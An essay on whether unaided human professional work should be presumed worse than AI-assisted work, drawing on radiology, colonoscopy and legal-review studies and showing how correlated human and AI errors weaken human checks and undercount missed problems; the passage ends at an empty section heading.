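# When human work done without AI is presumed deficient: what happens to oversight

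## What does it mean to presume that unaided human work is deficient?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now read medical scans, search company accounts for misstatements and review computer code, mostly alongside people trained to do the same work. Anyone who wanted to bring such a tool into a profession used to have to show that it was good enough. In some workplaces this is reversing, and the person who worked without the tool, or overruled it, has to explain why. Under this *presumption of deficiency*, unaided human work counts as substandard unless someone shows otherwise. Strictly, *unaided* work is a judgment that a person made and recorded before seeing any AI output on the case. The presumption affects both how professionals are treated and safety, because one way an institution finds out that its AI is wrong is through people who judge cases for themselves.

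A radiologist may see only a blur from the patient's breathing where software has marked a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung, on a chest CT scan. If the radiologist reports a clot anyway, nobody asks why. But if the radiologist reports no clot, the file contains two conflicting findings, and whoever opens it later will probably want reasons only for the radiologist's finding.

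Disagreements of this kind can become rarer with time. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced AI for this diagnosis. The radiologists at first rejected 30% of the clots the software flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12%. Perhaps they had learned that the tool was usually right, or perhaps they had stopped looking as hard. Patient mortality did not change, which is somewhat reassuring, but we cannot tell from the rate of agreement alone which explanation is right.

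Carey (2026), in *ECR*, reported that some in the audience at a session of that year's European Congress of Radiology worried that a disagreement with AI might count against them. Hugh Harvey, a British radiologist, replied that trends matter more than single cases. He said that when a whole department keeps disagreeing with the AI, the AI is at fault, but when one radiologist is alone in disagreeing, "maybe you have a problem with that radiologist." This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it fails if the colleagues saw the software's marks before making up their minds, because their agreement with the software is then partly a repeat of its opinion.

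### Who must produce evidence, and who loses a tie

A *burden of proof* determines who must produce evidence and who loses if the evidence is closely balanced. Lawyers treat these as separate burdens. In *Schaffer v. Weast*, a US Supreme Court opinion, O'Connor (2005) called the first the burden of production and the second the burden of persuasion.

The facts of that case show that the burden of persuasion can decide the outcome. Parents in Maryland objected to the education plan that a school district had offered their son, who had learning disabilities. An administrative judge found the evidence close, put the burden on the parents, and ruled for the district. A federal court then moved the burden to the district. The same judge reconsidered the same plan, found the evidence evenly balanced, and ruled for the parents. An appeals court later put the burden back on the parents, as the side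 seeking relief, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision. O'Connor declined to assume that every such plan was invalid until the district proved it sound. A presumption of deficiency makes that assumption about unaided professional work.

Defaults probably decide a larger share of cases in ordinary professional work than in litigation. O'Connor thought that very few cases end in a true tie. *You Prove It! Why Should I?* (1994) discusses an account on which a burden of proof exists to compensate for uncertainty and drops out of the decision when there is none. If a second scan shows the clot plainly, it no longer matters who had to justify what. But a court hears evidence from both sides before it falls back on the burden, and a hospital or an audit firm mostly does not. When two readers disagree about a scan on a busy afternoon, nobody holds a hearing, and the default settles it.

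An institution can also adopt a presumption without evidence that it is true. *Presumptions as Moral Heuristics* (Crummey, 2025) describes legal presumptions as practical instructions for how a decision-maker should proceed until someone meets a particular evidentiary burden. A hospital can therefore presume that its radiologists do worse without AI even if it has never measured their unassisted performance. To rebut the presumption, a radiologist would need an *unassisted human baseline*, a maintained record of how well people perform the task without AI, used to measure both the people and the AI. If nobody keeps one, the radiologist bears the burden of production but has no evidence to meet it, so the presumption is rebuttable only in theory.

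### Three strengths of the norm

The mildest version is a *duty to adopt*, under which failing to consult an available AI tool is a fault. Medicine is moving towards one. Physicians Practice's *Tech at warp speed* (2026), a trade-press survey of legal opinion, suggested that courts could eventually see not using AI as negligent. A duty to adopt can leave human judgment intact. The radiologist in the example satisfies it by writing down a reading before opening the software's result and comparing the two. The hospital then has an *independent check*, a second judgment whose errors are not caused by, or copied from, the first. Whether the hospital gets this check depends on how it implements the duty, because an instruction to "consult the tool" does not specify when to consult it.

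Under a *duty to justify an override*, a person who consulted the AI and disagreed must give reasons, while a person who agreed need not. Suppose a radiologist has to give those reasons on a form that takes five minutes. In a clear case she will fill it in, but in a doubtful one she has an incentive to agree, because disagreeing takes five minutes and leaves a record. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in EU institutions, says in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that operators may also hold back from overriding a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right.

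There is still a fair case for asking people to give reasons when they override the software, because reasons help to find both mistaken overrides and the software's own mistakes. Harvey put the discrepancies that radiologists see in AI results at up to 5% to 10%, many of them harmless, and complained that very few reach the published safety record. The problem is requiring reasons only when people disagree with the software. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets in which people and AI judged the same cases, from skin lesions to faked videos. The AI disagreed with the person and was right in 21% of all cases, and disagreed and was wrong in 13%. On those figures, the person was right in nearly four out of ten disagreements, so a rule that makes disagreeing harder discourages correct overrides as well as mistaken ones.

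Professional bodies can avoid the asymmetry with little effort, at least in record-keeping. A preview text of the American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* suggested that practices might track how often users override AI results, to find users who need more training or models that perform badly. Such monitoring is much less demanding than a duty to give reasons, but it too singles out the people who disagree. The version put to the College's Council in 2026 has practices log acceptances as well as rejections and overrides. The American College of Radiology (2026) announced that the Council approved the parameter at its annual meeting. Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, go further and propose that accountants explain the advice they accept as well as the advice they reject. They have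 not yet tested whether this improves anyone's judgment, and they concede that compulsory verification can become a formality.

The strongest version of this presumption removes the human step. *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a workflow in which an AI screening system clears the normal results and passes only the abnormal ones to a radiologist. In software, the company StrongDM has adopted rules against people writing or reviewing its code. Such arrangements may save a great deal of labour, and they may even be more accurate. But they end the human check on every case the system handles alone. If the software clears a scan that shows a tumour, no radiologist is in a position to disagree, and the error surfaces only when the patient falls ill or someone reviews a sample of the cleared scans.

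### Why the order of judgment matters

A radiologist can work unaided, work with AI, or check AI, and job descriptions tend not to distinguish between these. Working with AI means forming a judgment with its output in view, while checking AI means examining that output for errors. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Standards for interpretation and reporting of imaging investigations* (2025), which govern reporting in the UK, call for checking: a named human author should review, verify and approve all AI-derived content, and nobody should use an AI-generated format to imply scrutiny "that has not taken place." But a radiologist can satisfy the first requirement by reading the AI's draft and finding nothing objectionable in it, which is a check, but not an independent one.

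The order of the readings affects what agreement between a radiologist and the software can show. If the radiologist records a reading before the software's result appears, the result cannot have influenced it, and agreement is evidence that both are right. If the result appears first, a mark on the image draws the radiologist's eye, and the absence of a mark makes it easier to move on. Agreement might then mean that the radiologist saw the same thing, or only that the radiologist saw the mark. Nobody can tell which afterwards, because there is no record of how the radiologist would have read the image alone.

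In Britain, the draft second edition of the Royal College of Radiologists' *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, out for consultation in 2026, calls for workflows in which the AI analysis is complete and available before a human reporter starts. Reporting before the AI has finished becomes "the rare event", after which the radiologist may want to go back and amend the report. The College wants trainees, however, to form their own interpretation with the AI's marks switched off, and it warns that marks embedded permanently in an image cannot be "unseen". The draft does not forbid consultants to switch the marks off too, but it treats independent reading as necessary only for learning and leaves it optional as a check on the software.

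Berger and colleagues measured the benefit of independent human judgment by comparing two arrangements. In the usual one, a person receives AI advice and then decides. In the other, a person and the AI judge separately, and a second person, also unaided, breaks any tie. The separate arrangement was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The researchers reconstructed this arrangement from judgments that people had already made without AI, rather than running it live. This was possible only because the original experimenters had kept those judgments.

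The separate arrangement's overall advantage over advice depended on how often the AI was right, which was 77% of the time. The arrangement beat advice by about 10 points when the AI was right, but did about 12 points worse when the AI was wrong. The tie-breaks explain the weaker result. When the AI had wrongly contradicted the first person, the second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, disagreed with it only 47% of the time, because people and AI tend to get the same cases wrong. People who received the same wrong advice after forming their own view kept that view 80% of the time. They also resisted good advice, accepting correct answers that contradicted them only 34% of the time.

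Recording a judgment before consulting the machine preserves the evidence that a check needs, but it may leave the person worse at learning from the machine, because a mistaken first estimate can become an anchor, as Huang and colleagues also acknowledge. Sending disagreements to a second reader helps with that, but in the datasets of Berger and colleagues between 22% and 49% of cases would have needed one. This would be a serious burden for a department short of radiologists.

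### The opposite complaint

Critics of AI also speak of an inverted burden of proof, but they are usually talking about AI systems rather than unaided human work. *The Evidence Ladder* (2025) argues that AI systems in welfare, policing, education and employment invert the burden because people must show that a system harmed them, while vendors rarely have to show that it works. As a legal remedy, Hiller and Sewell propose in *Presumptions of AI Malfunction* a rebuttable presumption that certain AI systems have malfunctioned, which would oblige developers or vendors to explain those systems.

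In these arguments, the burden falls on someone affected by a decision, such as a benefits claimant, who has to show that the machine did harm. A presumption of deficiency puts the burden on the professional instead, to show that human work was good enough. Both complaints can be true of the same hospital. A vendor may have shown little about how its software performs on local patients, while a radiologist who overrules the software has to write a paragraph explaining why. In both cases, the software's output stands until someone else refutes it.

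The EDPS recommends another presumption, "automation by default", for settings where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations. The organisation using the system should treat it as though it were operating alone and provide effective oversight on that basis. The EDPS cites a risk-scoring tool at Durham Constabulary in England, where officers made the final custody decisions but frequently followed the score. The EDPS worries that the human contribution depends too much on the machine to count as a decision, whereas a presumption of deficiency penalises people for working without the machine.

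### Written rules and unwritten ones

Formal norms come from law and professional standards, and so far the professional standards are milder than people fear. The American College of Radiology cautions that its practice parameter does not set a legal standard of care, and that departing from it does not by itself mean a practitioner fell short. It suggests that practitioners who depart from it substantially consider recording why. The College also defines a qualified user of imaging AI as someone able to interpret the images without it, but this definition concerns training and does not call for an ongoing record of how well the person still reads images without AI.

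Informal norms come from employers, insurers, clients and peers, and can take effect before written rules do. A radiologist can look up what a written rule requires, but one with a reputation for repeatedly disagreeing with the software has no set standard to meet and no way to appeal. There is little evidence about these norms. Harvey's remark shows how one experienced radiologist thinks about outliers, but not that any hospital has disciplined one. Jurors also bring their own expectations. Michael Bernstein, a diagnostic-imaging researcher, suggested to AJMC (2026) that overestimating AI's accuracy could help explain why people see radiologists as more liable when they contradict it.

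Unwritten norms can also become written ones. In law, the standard of care is the level of conduct a court expects of a reasonably competent professional. David Simon, a law professor at Northeastern University, told Physicians Practice that whether failing to use AI breaches that standard depends on how widely the field uses the technology. He expects the change to come gradually, one subspecialty at a time. If he is right, hospitals that buy the software for cost or convenience are helping to set the standard by which courts will later judge doctors who work without it.

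## Is human judgment without AI in fact worse?

The presumption that people do worse without AI is true of many of the tasks that researchers have measured. The evidence goes back at least to the 1950s, when psychologists compared experts with simple formulas and the experts mostly did worse.

### Formulas against experts

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of using information about a person to predict, for example, whether a prisoner will break parole. A clinician can weigh the information mentally, or a clerk can put it into a formula worked out from past cases. Meehl found about twenty studies that tried both, and in all but one the formula did at least as well as the clinician.

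In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl cited nearly a hundred such comparisons, with much the same result. In one, clinicians judged from a personality test whether psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic. They were right 62% of the time on average, and the best clinician was right 67% of the time. A rule that added three of the test scores and subtracted two others was right 70% of the time. The clinicians improved when they could see the rule's answer, but they would have done better still by copying it.

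Part of the explanation is that a formula always gives the same answer to the same facts, while a person may not. Experts also seldom find out how their predictions turned out. But they can still notice useful information. In another study that Dawes, Faust and Meehl describe, pathologists examined biopsies from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. Their overall ratings of severity had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the features they had noted in the slides did predict survival. The pathologists had identified relevant features but combined them poorly. This limits how far the old results apply to AI, because Meehl's formulas relied on people to observe the features, whereas software that reads scans can also do the observing.

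*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), by William Grove and colleagues, pooled 136 studies from medicine and psychology and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Formulas were clearly more accurate in 63 studies and clinicians in eight. In the other 65, nearly half, the two were about equally accurate, though a lower cost would still be a reason to use the formula.

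Meehl supplied the best-known objection. If a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but you know that he broke his leg this morning, you would be right to ignore the formula. It leaves out broken legs because they are too rare to show up in the past cases it is based on. Dawes, Faust and Meehl accepted this, but they thought that experts see such exceptions too often. When experts are free to overrule a formula, their mistaken corrections outnumber the good ones. They suggested that experts who overruled the formula only rarely might beat it, but nobody had properly tested that.

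This is probably the best argument for making people justify an override. It fits the figures from Berger and colleagues, in which people were right in fewer than half of their disagreements with AI. The argument's strength in a given workplace depends on how good the formula is. Many American judges see a risk score before they decide whether to release a defendant, and *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the evidence on such scores. A common measure of these tools is AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a tool ranks a randomly chosen defendant who reoffends above a randomly chosen one who doesn't. A coin toss scores 0.5, a perfect tool scores 1, and pretrial tools score between 0.64 and 0.73.

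A weak formula leaves more room for people to improve on it by noticing important facts it omits. A judge may notice remorse or a gang tattoo that an algorithm's score leaves out, though fatigue or a defendant's manner can also mislead the judge. Comparisons of judges with algorithms give mixed results, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. Judges often override the scores, and there is little evidence on when this helps.

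### Breast screening

Medicine has better evidence because hospitals can run randomised trials. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy.

In most European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. In Germany, this double reading caught only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to figures in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

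The most important trial is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women at four Swedish sites to have their mammograms read with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Mammograms in the top category, about 7% of the total, went to two radiologists, and almost all the rest went to one. The radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to switch on the software's marks only at the end of their reading. The sixteen radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group they would read for, so it is unlikely that one group had better readers.

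Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported that AI support led to 29% more cancers detected and 44% fewer readings, with almost no change in false alarms. The trial's main outcome took longer to measure because it was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening and the next one due. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial did show that AI support was not appreciably worse, which was all it had set out to show.

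| | Two radiologists without AI | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| False alarms | 765 | 772 |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Interval cancers | 93 | 82 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |

Sensitivity here is the share of all these cancers, screen-detected and interval, that screening found. On that measure, the miss rate fell from about 26% to about 20%. However, AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening, while only 11 fewer appeared in the interval. Because the groups were randomly assigned, both should have started with about the same number of cancers. Most of the extra 76 therefore cannot be cancers that would otherwise have surfaced within two years. They would probably have been found at a later screening, or in some cases never. Many were still worth finding, since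 most were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes, and the mildest form of non-invasive cancer did not increase. But the number of extra cancers overstates how many women were in danger of a missed diagnosis before their next screening.

The MASAI trial compared two ways of organising people. A radiologist read every scan in both groups, and there was no group in which the software worked alone or one radiologist worked without it. One radiologist with software mostly did at least as well as two without, which counts against unaided double reading as a system. The trial did not test whether a particular radiologist is less accurate than the software. The radiologists also often overruled the software. They had instructions to recall every woman in the very highest risk group unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, and they recalled only 39% of them. Hernström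 and colleagues credit this discarding of doubtful findings with keeping false alarms low. The radiologists may have been recognising real exceptions that the software did not account for.

The largest study outside trials, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), followed more than 460,000 women in Germany whose radiologists chose, scan by scan, whether to use AI. Before statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without. After adjustment, the rates were 6.7 and 5.7, and slightly fewer women had to come back for further tests with AI. The adjustment matters because the radiologists' choices were far from random. Some used the AI viewer to get quickly through scans that the software had tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software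 for the harder ones.

The German software's alerts come closer to a direct test of unaided reading. An alert appeared when a radiologist judged a scan unsuspicious but the software rated it highly suspicious, and the radiologist could then reconsider. Radiologists changed their minds about 1,077 scans, and 204 of those women had breast cancer. Radiologists found about a tenth as many cancers, 20, in scans that the software had tagged as normal.

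That ratio probably makes the software look better than it is, because the radiologists spent less time on scans tagged as normal, typically 16 seconds against 30 for scans with neither a tag nor an alert. The software also analysed the control group's scans, and radiologists there found 25 cancers in scans it had tagged as normal. That is about 23 per 100,000 tagged scans, compared with 13 in the AI group. The cancers were few and the groups were not randomised, so this is only a hint that the tag made radiologists less likely to catch cancers the software had missed.

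Many Swedish regions have already started using the method without waiting for a second randomised trial, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. A British trial, EDITH, is due to begin recruiting, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) rates the certainty of the MASAI evidence as moderate, because it comes from one programme using one AI system, and that of the non-randomised studies as very low. I expect the next trials to agree with MASAI on workload, which depends largely on where a programme sets its thresholds, and to vary more on detection.

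### Colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, benign growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software highlights anything suspicious in the video. The usual measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Soleymanjahi and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Polyp Detection* (2024), pooled 44 randomised trials and found that software raised this rate from about 37% to about 45%. By that measure, doctors do worse without the software. But it made little difference to the number of advanced growths they found, which are the ones most likely to become cancer.

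Guideline panels looked at this kind of evidence in 2025 and disagreed. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy weakly recommended the software, a panel working with the medical journal *BMJ* weakly recommended against using it routinely, and the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation. They largely agreed that the software finds more adenomas. They disagreed about how much this helps patients, because nobody has shown directly that finding more small growths prevents cancer deaths, and patients with adenomas often have to come back for further colonoscopies.

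The adenoma detection rate may be becoming a less meaningful measure of doctors' work. Doctors with high rates have fewer patients who later develop bowel cancer, probably because they inspect more carefully. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to the journal *Endoscopy*, argues that software can raise the rate without making the inspection more careful, by pointing out tiny growths already in view. It also cites a three-year Japanese study in which doctors using software found adenomas in more patients, but doctors without it found significantly more large adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. The letter suggests that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. The study was observational, so it doesn't establish that the software does harm, but it is a good reason not to treat a lower adenoma count as proof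 of worse work.

Results also vary more in routine practice than in trials. For *When AI Meets Expertise*, Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists and found that most of those late in their careers had stopped using the software because its false alarms distracted them. Others doubted its performance but kept using it, hoping that later versions would be better. Barkun and colleagues suspect that some may also have been reluctant to seem resistant to progress. If so, those doctors are responding to an informal duty to adopt the software while guideline bodies still disagree about whether it helps patients.

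### People working with AI

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When the AI was the better one, adding a person tended to lower performance. The AI systems in these experiments are now several generations old, so the result is best read as historical.

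Later work has found the same weakness in how people take advice. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, paid people online to judge whether statements were true, with or without an AI's estimate. When the AI was confident, people would have been more accurate if they had followed it. They understood roughly how good the AI was, but overrated their own information. The best arrangement let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave people the rest. Showing people the AI's estimate on those cases added almost nothing.

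That experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. In the August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from mid-2026, the best collaboration would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. They calculated this from the earlier participants' behaviour without running a new experiment, and those participants were laypeople checking statements from a database. Even so, the estimate is a serious challenge to the assumption that a person always adds something.

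A legal study from July 2026 is more encouraging about people who have AI help. In a default judgment, a court rules for the party that brought the case because the other side never responded. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) had 66 law students check debt-collection cases against seven legal requirements. Half of the reviews used an AI assistant that made recommendations and cited the passages behind them. Students without the assistant were less accurate than the AI on every requirement. Students with it were about 5 percentage points more accurate than those without and took a quarter less time. They also did slightly better than the AI alone on six of the seven requirements, though that difference was not statistically significant.

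Accuracy, however, combines missed defects with wrongly rejected filings, and the two are not equally important for someone whose job is to catch problems. Unaided students caught 91% of the defects concerning the date of the last payment, which decides whether a claim is too old, compared with 97% for students with AI. The unaided students' lower accuracy on this requirement came mostly from rejecting filings that were in order. They caught slightly more defects in the debtor's address than the aided students did. But when a creditor had asked for more than its original complaint allowed, they caught only 61% of cases, compared with 94% for the aided students. A court worried about wrongful judgments would care far more about that last gap than about the overall score.

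### From the average to the case

A hospital that applies a trial's average result to one radiologist's reading of one scan assumes that its patients, equipment and working conditions resemble those in the trial. Sometimes they do not, and the trial's comparison may also have favored one side.

Many comparisons use test sets that researchers have enriched with cancers, because cancer is rare in ordinary screening. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, notes that AI beat radiologists in reader studies, with an AUC of 0.87 against 0.81, but did about as well as them when researchers used the radiologists' original readings from ordinary screening. Enrichment doesn't seem to inflate the AI's score, since Ciurescu and colleagues found that its average was almost identical on enriched and ordinary samples. A likelier explanation is that radiologists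 perform worse in an experiment than at work. But using the original readings biases the comparison in the radiologists' favour, because those readings determined which women had further tests. Some cancers that only the AI would have flagged may therefore never have been counted.

The software's performance also varies widely between places. Ciurescu and colleagues found an average AUC of 0.89 across 14 studies, but they calculate that it could plausibly fall between 0.73 and 0.96 in a new screening programme. In one group of women, the software scored 0.83 and radiologists reading the same scans scored 0.93. In a Korean group, the software scored 0.80 and radiologists scored 0.74. Presuming that radiologists are worse would have been right for the Korean group but wrong for the other, and a hospital cannot tell which group its own patients resemble without testing the software on them.

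The same applies to groups of patients within a programme. Dense breast tissue can hide tumours, and doctors often propose AI as a remedy, yet only seven of the 26 studies in the review reported results by breast density. In MASAI, Gommers and colleagues found that the gain in sensitivity held across ages and densities. The results were less reassuring for invasive lobular cancer, which can be hard to see on a mammogram. AI-supported reading found 31 of these cancers, and double reading without AI found 40. That difference could easily be chance, but the trial does not support presuming that unaided readers are worse at detecting this cancer.

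Software and equipment change too. MASAI tested version 1.7.0 of one product on mammography machines from one manufacturer, and Ciurescu and colleagues cite evidence that risk scores can mean different things on different manufacturers' machines. The German study is somewhat reassuring because it included machines from five manufacturers, and the developers updated the AI models three times during the study. Still, a presumption based on a trial of one version needs fresh evidence when the software changes substantially, and that evidence may favour the software more strongly.

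Finally, the people in a comparison may perform worse than they could because they are tired or rushed. The Los Angeles court in the default-judgment study gives its staff about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements. In a sample of 92 requests, the court rejected none on the grounds that Worledge and colleagues examined, although six had defects that should have ruled out a judgment. The law students had up to ten minutes and a checklist. They correctly rejected 8 of the 11 reviews that involved such defects without AI, and 9 of 11 with it. These numbers are very small, and the students did not review the same sample as the court. But most of the improvement over the court seems to have come from the extra time and the checklist rather than from AI.

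The court handles as many as 30,000 of these requests a year, so six more minutes on each would take about 3,000 hours of staff time, and AI may well be cheaper. But if a court compares its AI with staff who have four minutes per case, it will blame human judgment for a failure that is partly due to staffing.

The evidence therefore supports presuming that people are less accurate without AI on particular tasks, where researchers have compared people with and without it under similar conditions and counted the errors that matter. They have done this for breast screening in Sweden, at least for double reading, but not yet for colonoscopy. Even in Sweden, the presumption is about how often unaided readers are right. Their usefulness for checking the software also depends on whether they catch the cases it gets wrong, as German radiologists did when they found 45 cancers in scans that software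 had tagged as normal.

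## Why keep a human check that is less accurate than the machine?

A reader who makes more mistakes than the software can still be useful if many of those mistakes are on cases the software gets right. The German radiologists may well have been less accurate overall than their software, but without them the 45 cancers it missed would probably have gone undetected for longer. A second reader's value depends on how many problems both readers miss, which you cannot work out from their accuracy alone.

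### How often both readers miss the same problem

Suppose that an AI misses a share *a* of the real problems and a person misses a share *h*. If their misses are independent, the person overlooks the same proportion of the AI's misses as of everything else, so the share that both miss is *a* times *h*. If their misses tend to fall on the same problems, the share is larger:

missed by both = *ah* + *r*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*h*(1 − *h*))

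Here *r* is the correlation between the two readers' misses, which is 0 when they are independent. The formula rearranges the definition of correlation. If each reader scores 1 for every problem missed and 0 for every problem found, the average product of their scores is the share of problems that both miss. Subtracting *ah* gives the covariance, and dividing that by the product of the two standard deviations, √(*a*(1 − *a*)) and √(*h*(1 − *h*)), gives *r*. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, apply the same formula to AI models that judge the same claims.

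Suppose an AI misses 10% of problems and a person misses 20%. If their misses are independent, both miss 2% of the problems, but if the correlation between their misses (*r*) is 0.5, both miss 8%. Out of 1,000 problems, the AI misses 100, and the person catches 80 of those in the first case but only 20 in the second. Each reader's miss rate is the same in both cases, so a hospital that tracks only each reader's accuracy would not notice the difference.

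The share of problems that both readers miss cannot exceed the smaller of their two miss rates, which here is 10%. At that limit, the person catches nothing that the AI missed. The correlation between their misses is then only about 0.67, because the person also misses at least 100 problems that the AI finds. A seemingly moderate correlation of 0.5 is therefore three-quarters of the way from independence to the point where the human check adds nothing.

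A reviewer whose errors are independent of the AI's can be more useful than a more accurate one whose errors overlap with the AI's. Suppose the AI misses 10% of problems, and the hospital replaces its reviewer with one who also misses only 10%, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the AI's. Together they would leave 5.5% of problems undetected, while the AI and an independent reviewer who misses 40% would leave only 4%. So training or software that makes reviewers more accurate can still leave more problems undetected if it does so by making them more like the AI.

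### Hard cases

Even people who never confer rarely make completely independent errors. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities separately write the same missile-defence program, then ran the programs on a million test cases. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, as *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) recounts. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had suggested a year earlier that such shared failures occur because some inputs are hard for everyone.

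Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 problems are easy and 200 are hard. The AI misses 5% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, while the person misses 10% and 60%. Their overall miss rates are still 10% and 20%. Even if neither influences the other, they both miss 4 of the easy problems and 36 of the hard ones, for a total of 40 instead of 20. A correlation of only 0.17 between their misses therefore doubles the number of undetected problems.

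Something similar happens with real diagnoses. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians' answers to more than 2,000 written cases with those of five large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The physicians, who did not see the models' answers, listed the correct diagnosis in 51% of cases overall, but in only 30% to 38% of the cases that a given model had missed. This suggests that the same cases tended to be hard for both, but the physicians could still correct many of the models' misses. Four of the five models beat the average physician, yet adding one physician's answers improved the results of all five. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so a physician would probably add less to a current one.

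There is some evidence that people and software miss different tumours on mammograms. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) examined 26 cancers on which one AI product and at least one radiologist had disagreed. The median size was 9 mm for cancers the AI missed and 21 mm for those a radiologist missed. This is encouraging, but the study is small, and because it included only disagreements, it cannot show how many cancers both missed.

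### Estimating what nobody found

An institution usually cannot count the problems that both readers missed, but it can try to estimate them. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, and seeing how many of a second catch already have marks. Software engineers use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection, by treating each inspector's finds as a catch. For two readers, the estimate is:

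total problems = AI finds × human finds ÷ finds in common

An independent human reader should find the same share of the problems the AI found as of all the problems. In the example, the AI finds 900 problems and the person finds 800. If they are independent, both find 720 of the same problems, and the estimated total is 900 × 800 ÷ 720 = 1,000, which is correct. If the correlation is 0.5, they have 780 in common and the estimate falls to about 923. Together they have found 920, so the hospital would conclude that about 3 problems remain undetected, when the real number is 80.

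| Out of 1,000 real problems | Independent | Shared hard cases (*r* = 0.17) | *r* = 0.5 | Ceiling (*r* = 0.67) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI misses that the person catches | 80 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| Finds in common | 720 | 740 | 780 | 800 |
| Estimated total | 1,000 | 973 | 923 | 900 |
| Estimated undetected | 20 | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| Actually undetected | 20 | 40 | 80 | 100 |

The estimated number of undetected problems looks more reassuring as the human check gets worse. The estimate is the number of problems only the AI found times the number only the human found, divided by the number both found. When the human and the AI miss the same problems, fewer problems appear on only one list, so the estimate falls. If a radiologist reports exactly what the software marked, the human-only count is zero, and so is the estimate of undetected cancers, however many were missed.

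Software engineers have run into this problem. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* found that estimates of the number of defects tended to be too low, most of all with fewer than four inspectors, and a person and an AI are only two. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also report underestimates, which occur because software inspections do not fully meet the method's assumptions. *A Comprehensive Evaluation* recommends models that allow some defects to be harder to find than others. But two readers give you only three numbers (the defects only the AI found, those only the person found and those both found), and these fit both a small total with independent readers and a larger total with readers who tend to find the same defects.

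Even unaided readers tend to miss the same hard cases, so it is safest to treat the estimate of undetected cancers as a minimum. A high estimate is a warning, but a low one is little reassurance without separate evidence that the readers are independent. The estimate can also be too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes how this happened when researchers compared two ways of extracting citations. The two methods tended to pick up different citations, and one also produced false matches. A hospital would likewise overestimate the undetected cancers if its radiologists and software specialised in different kinds, and it would need to remove false alarms from both lists before using the formula.

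### False alarms and mistaken corrections

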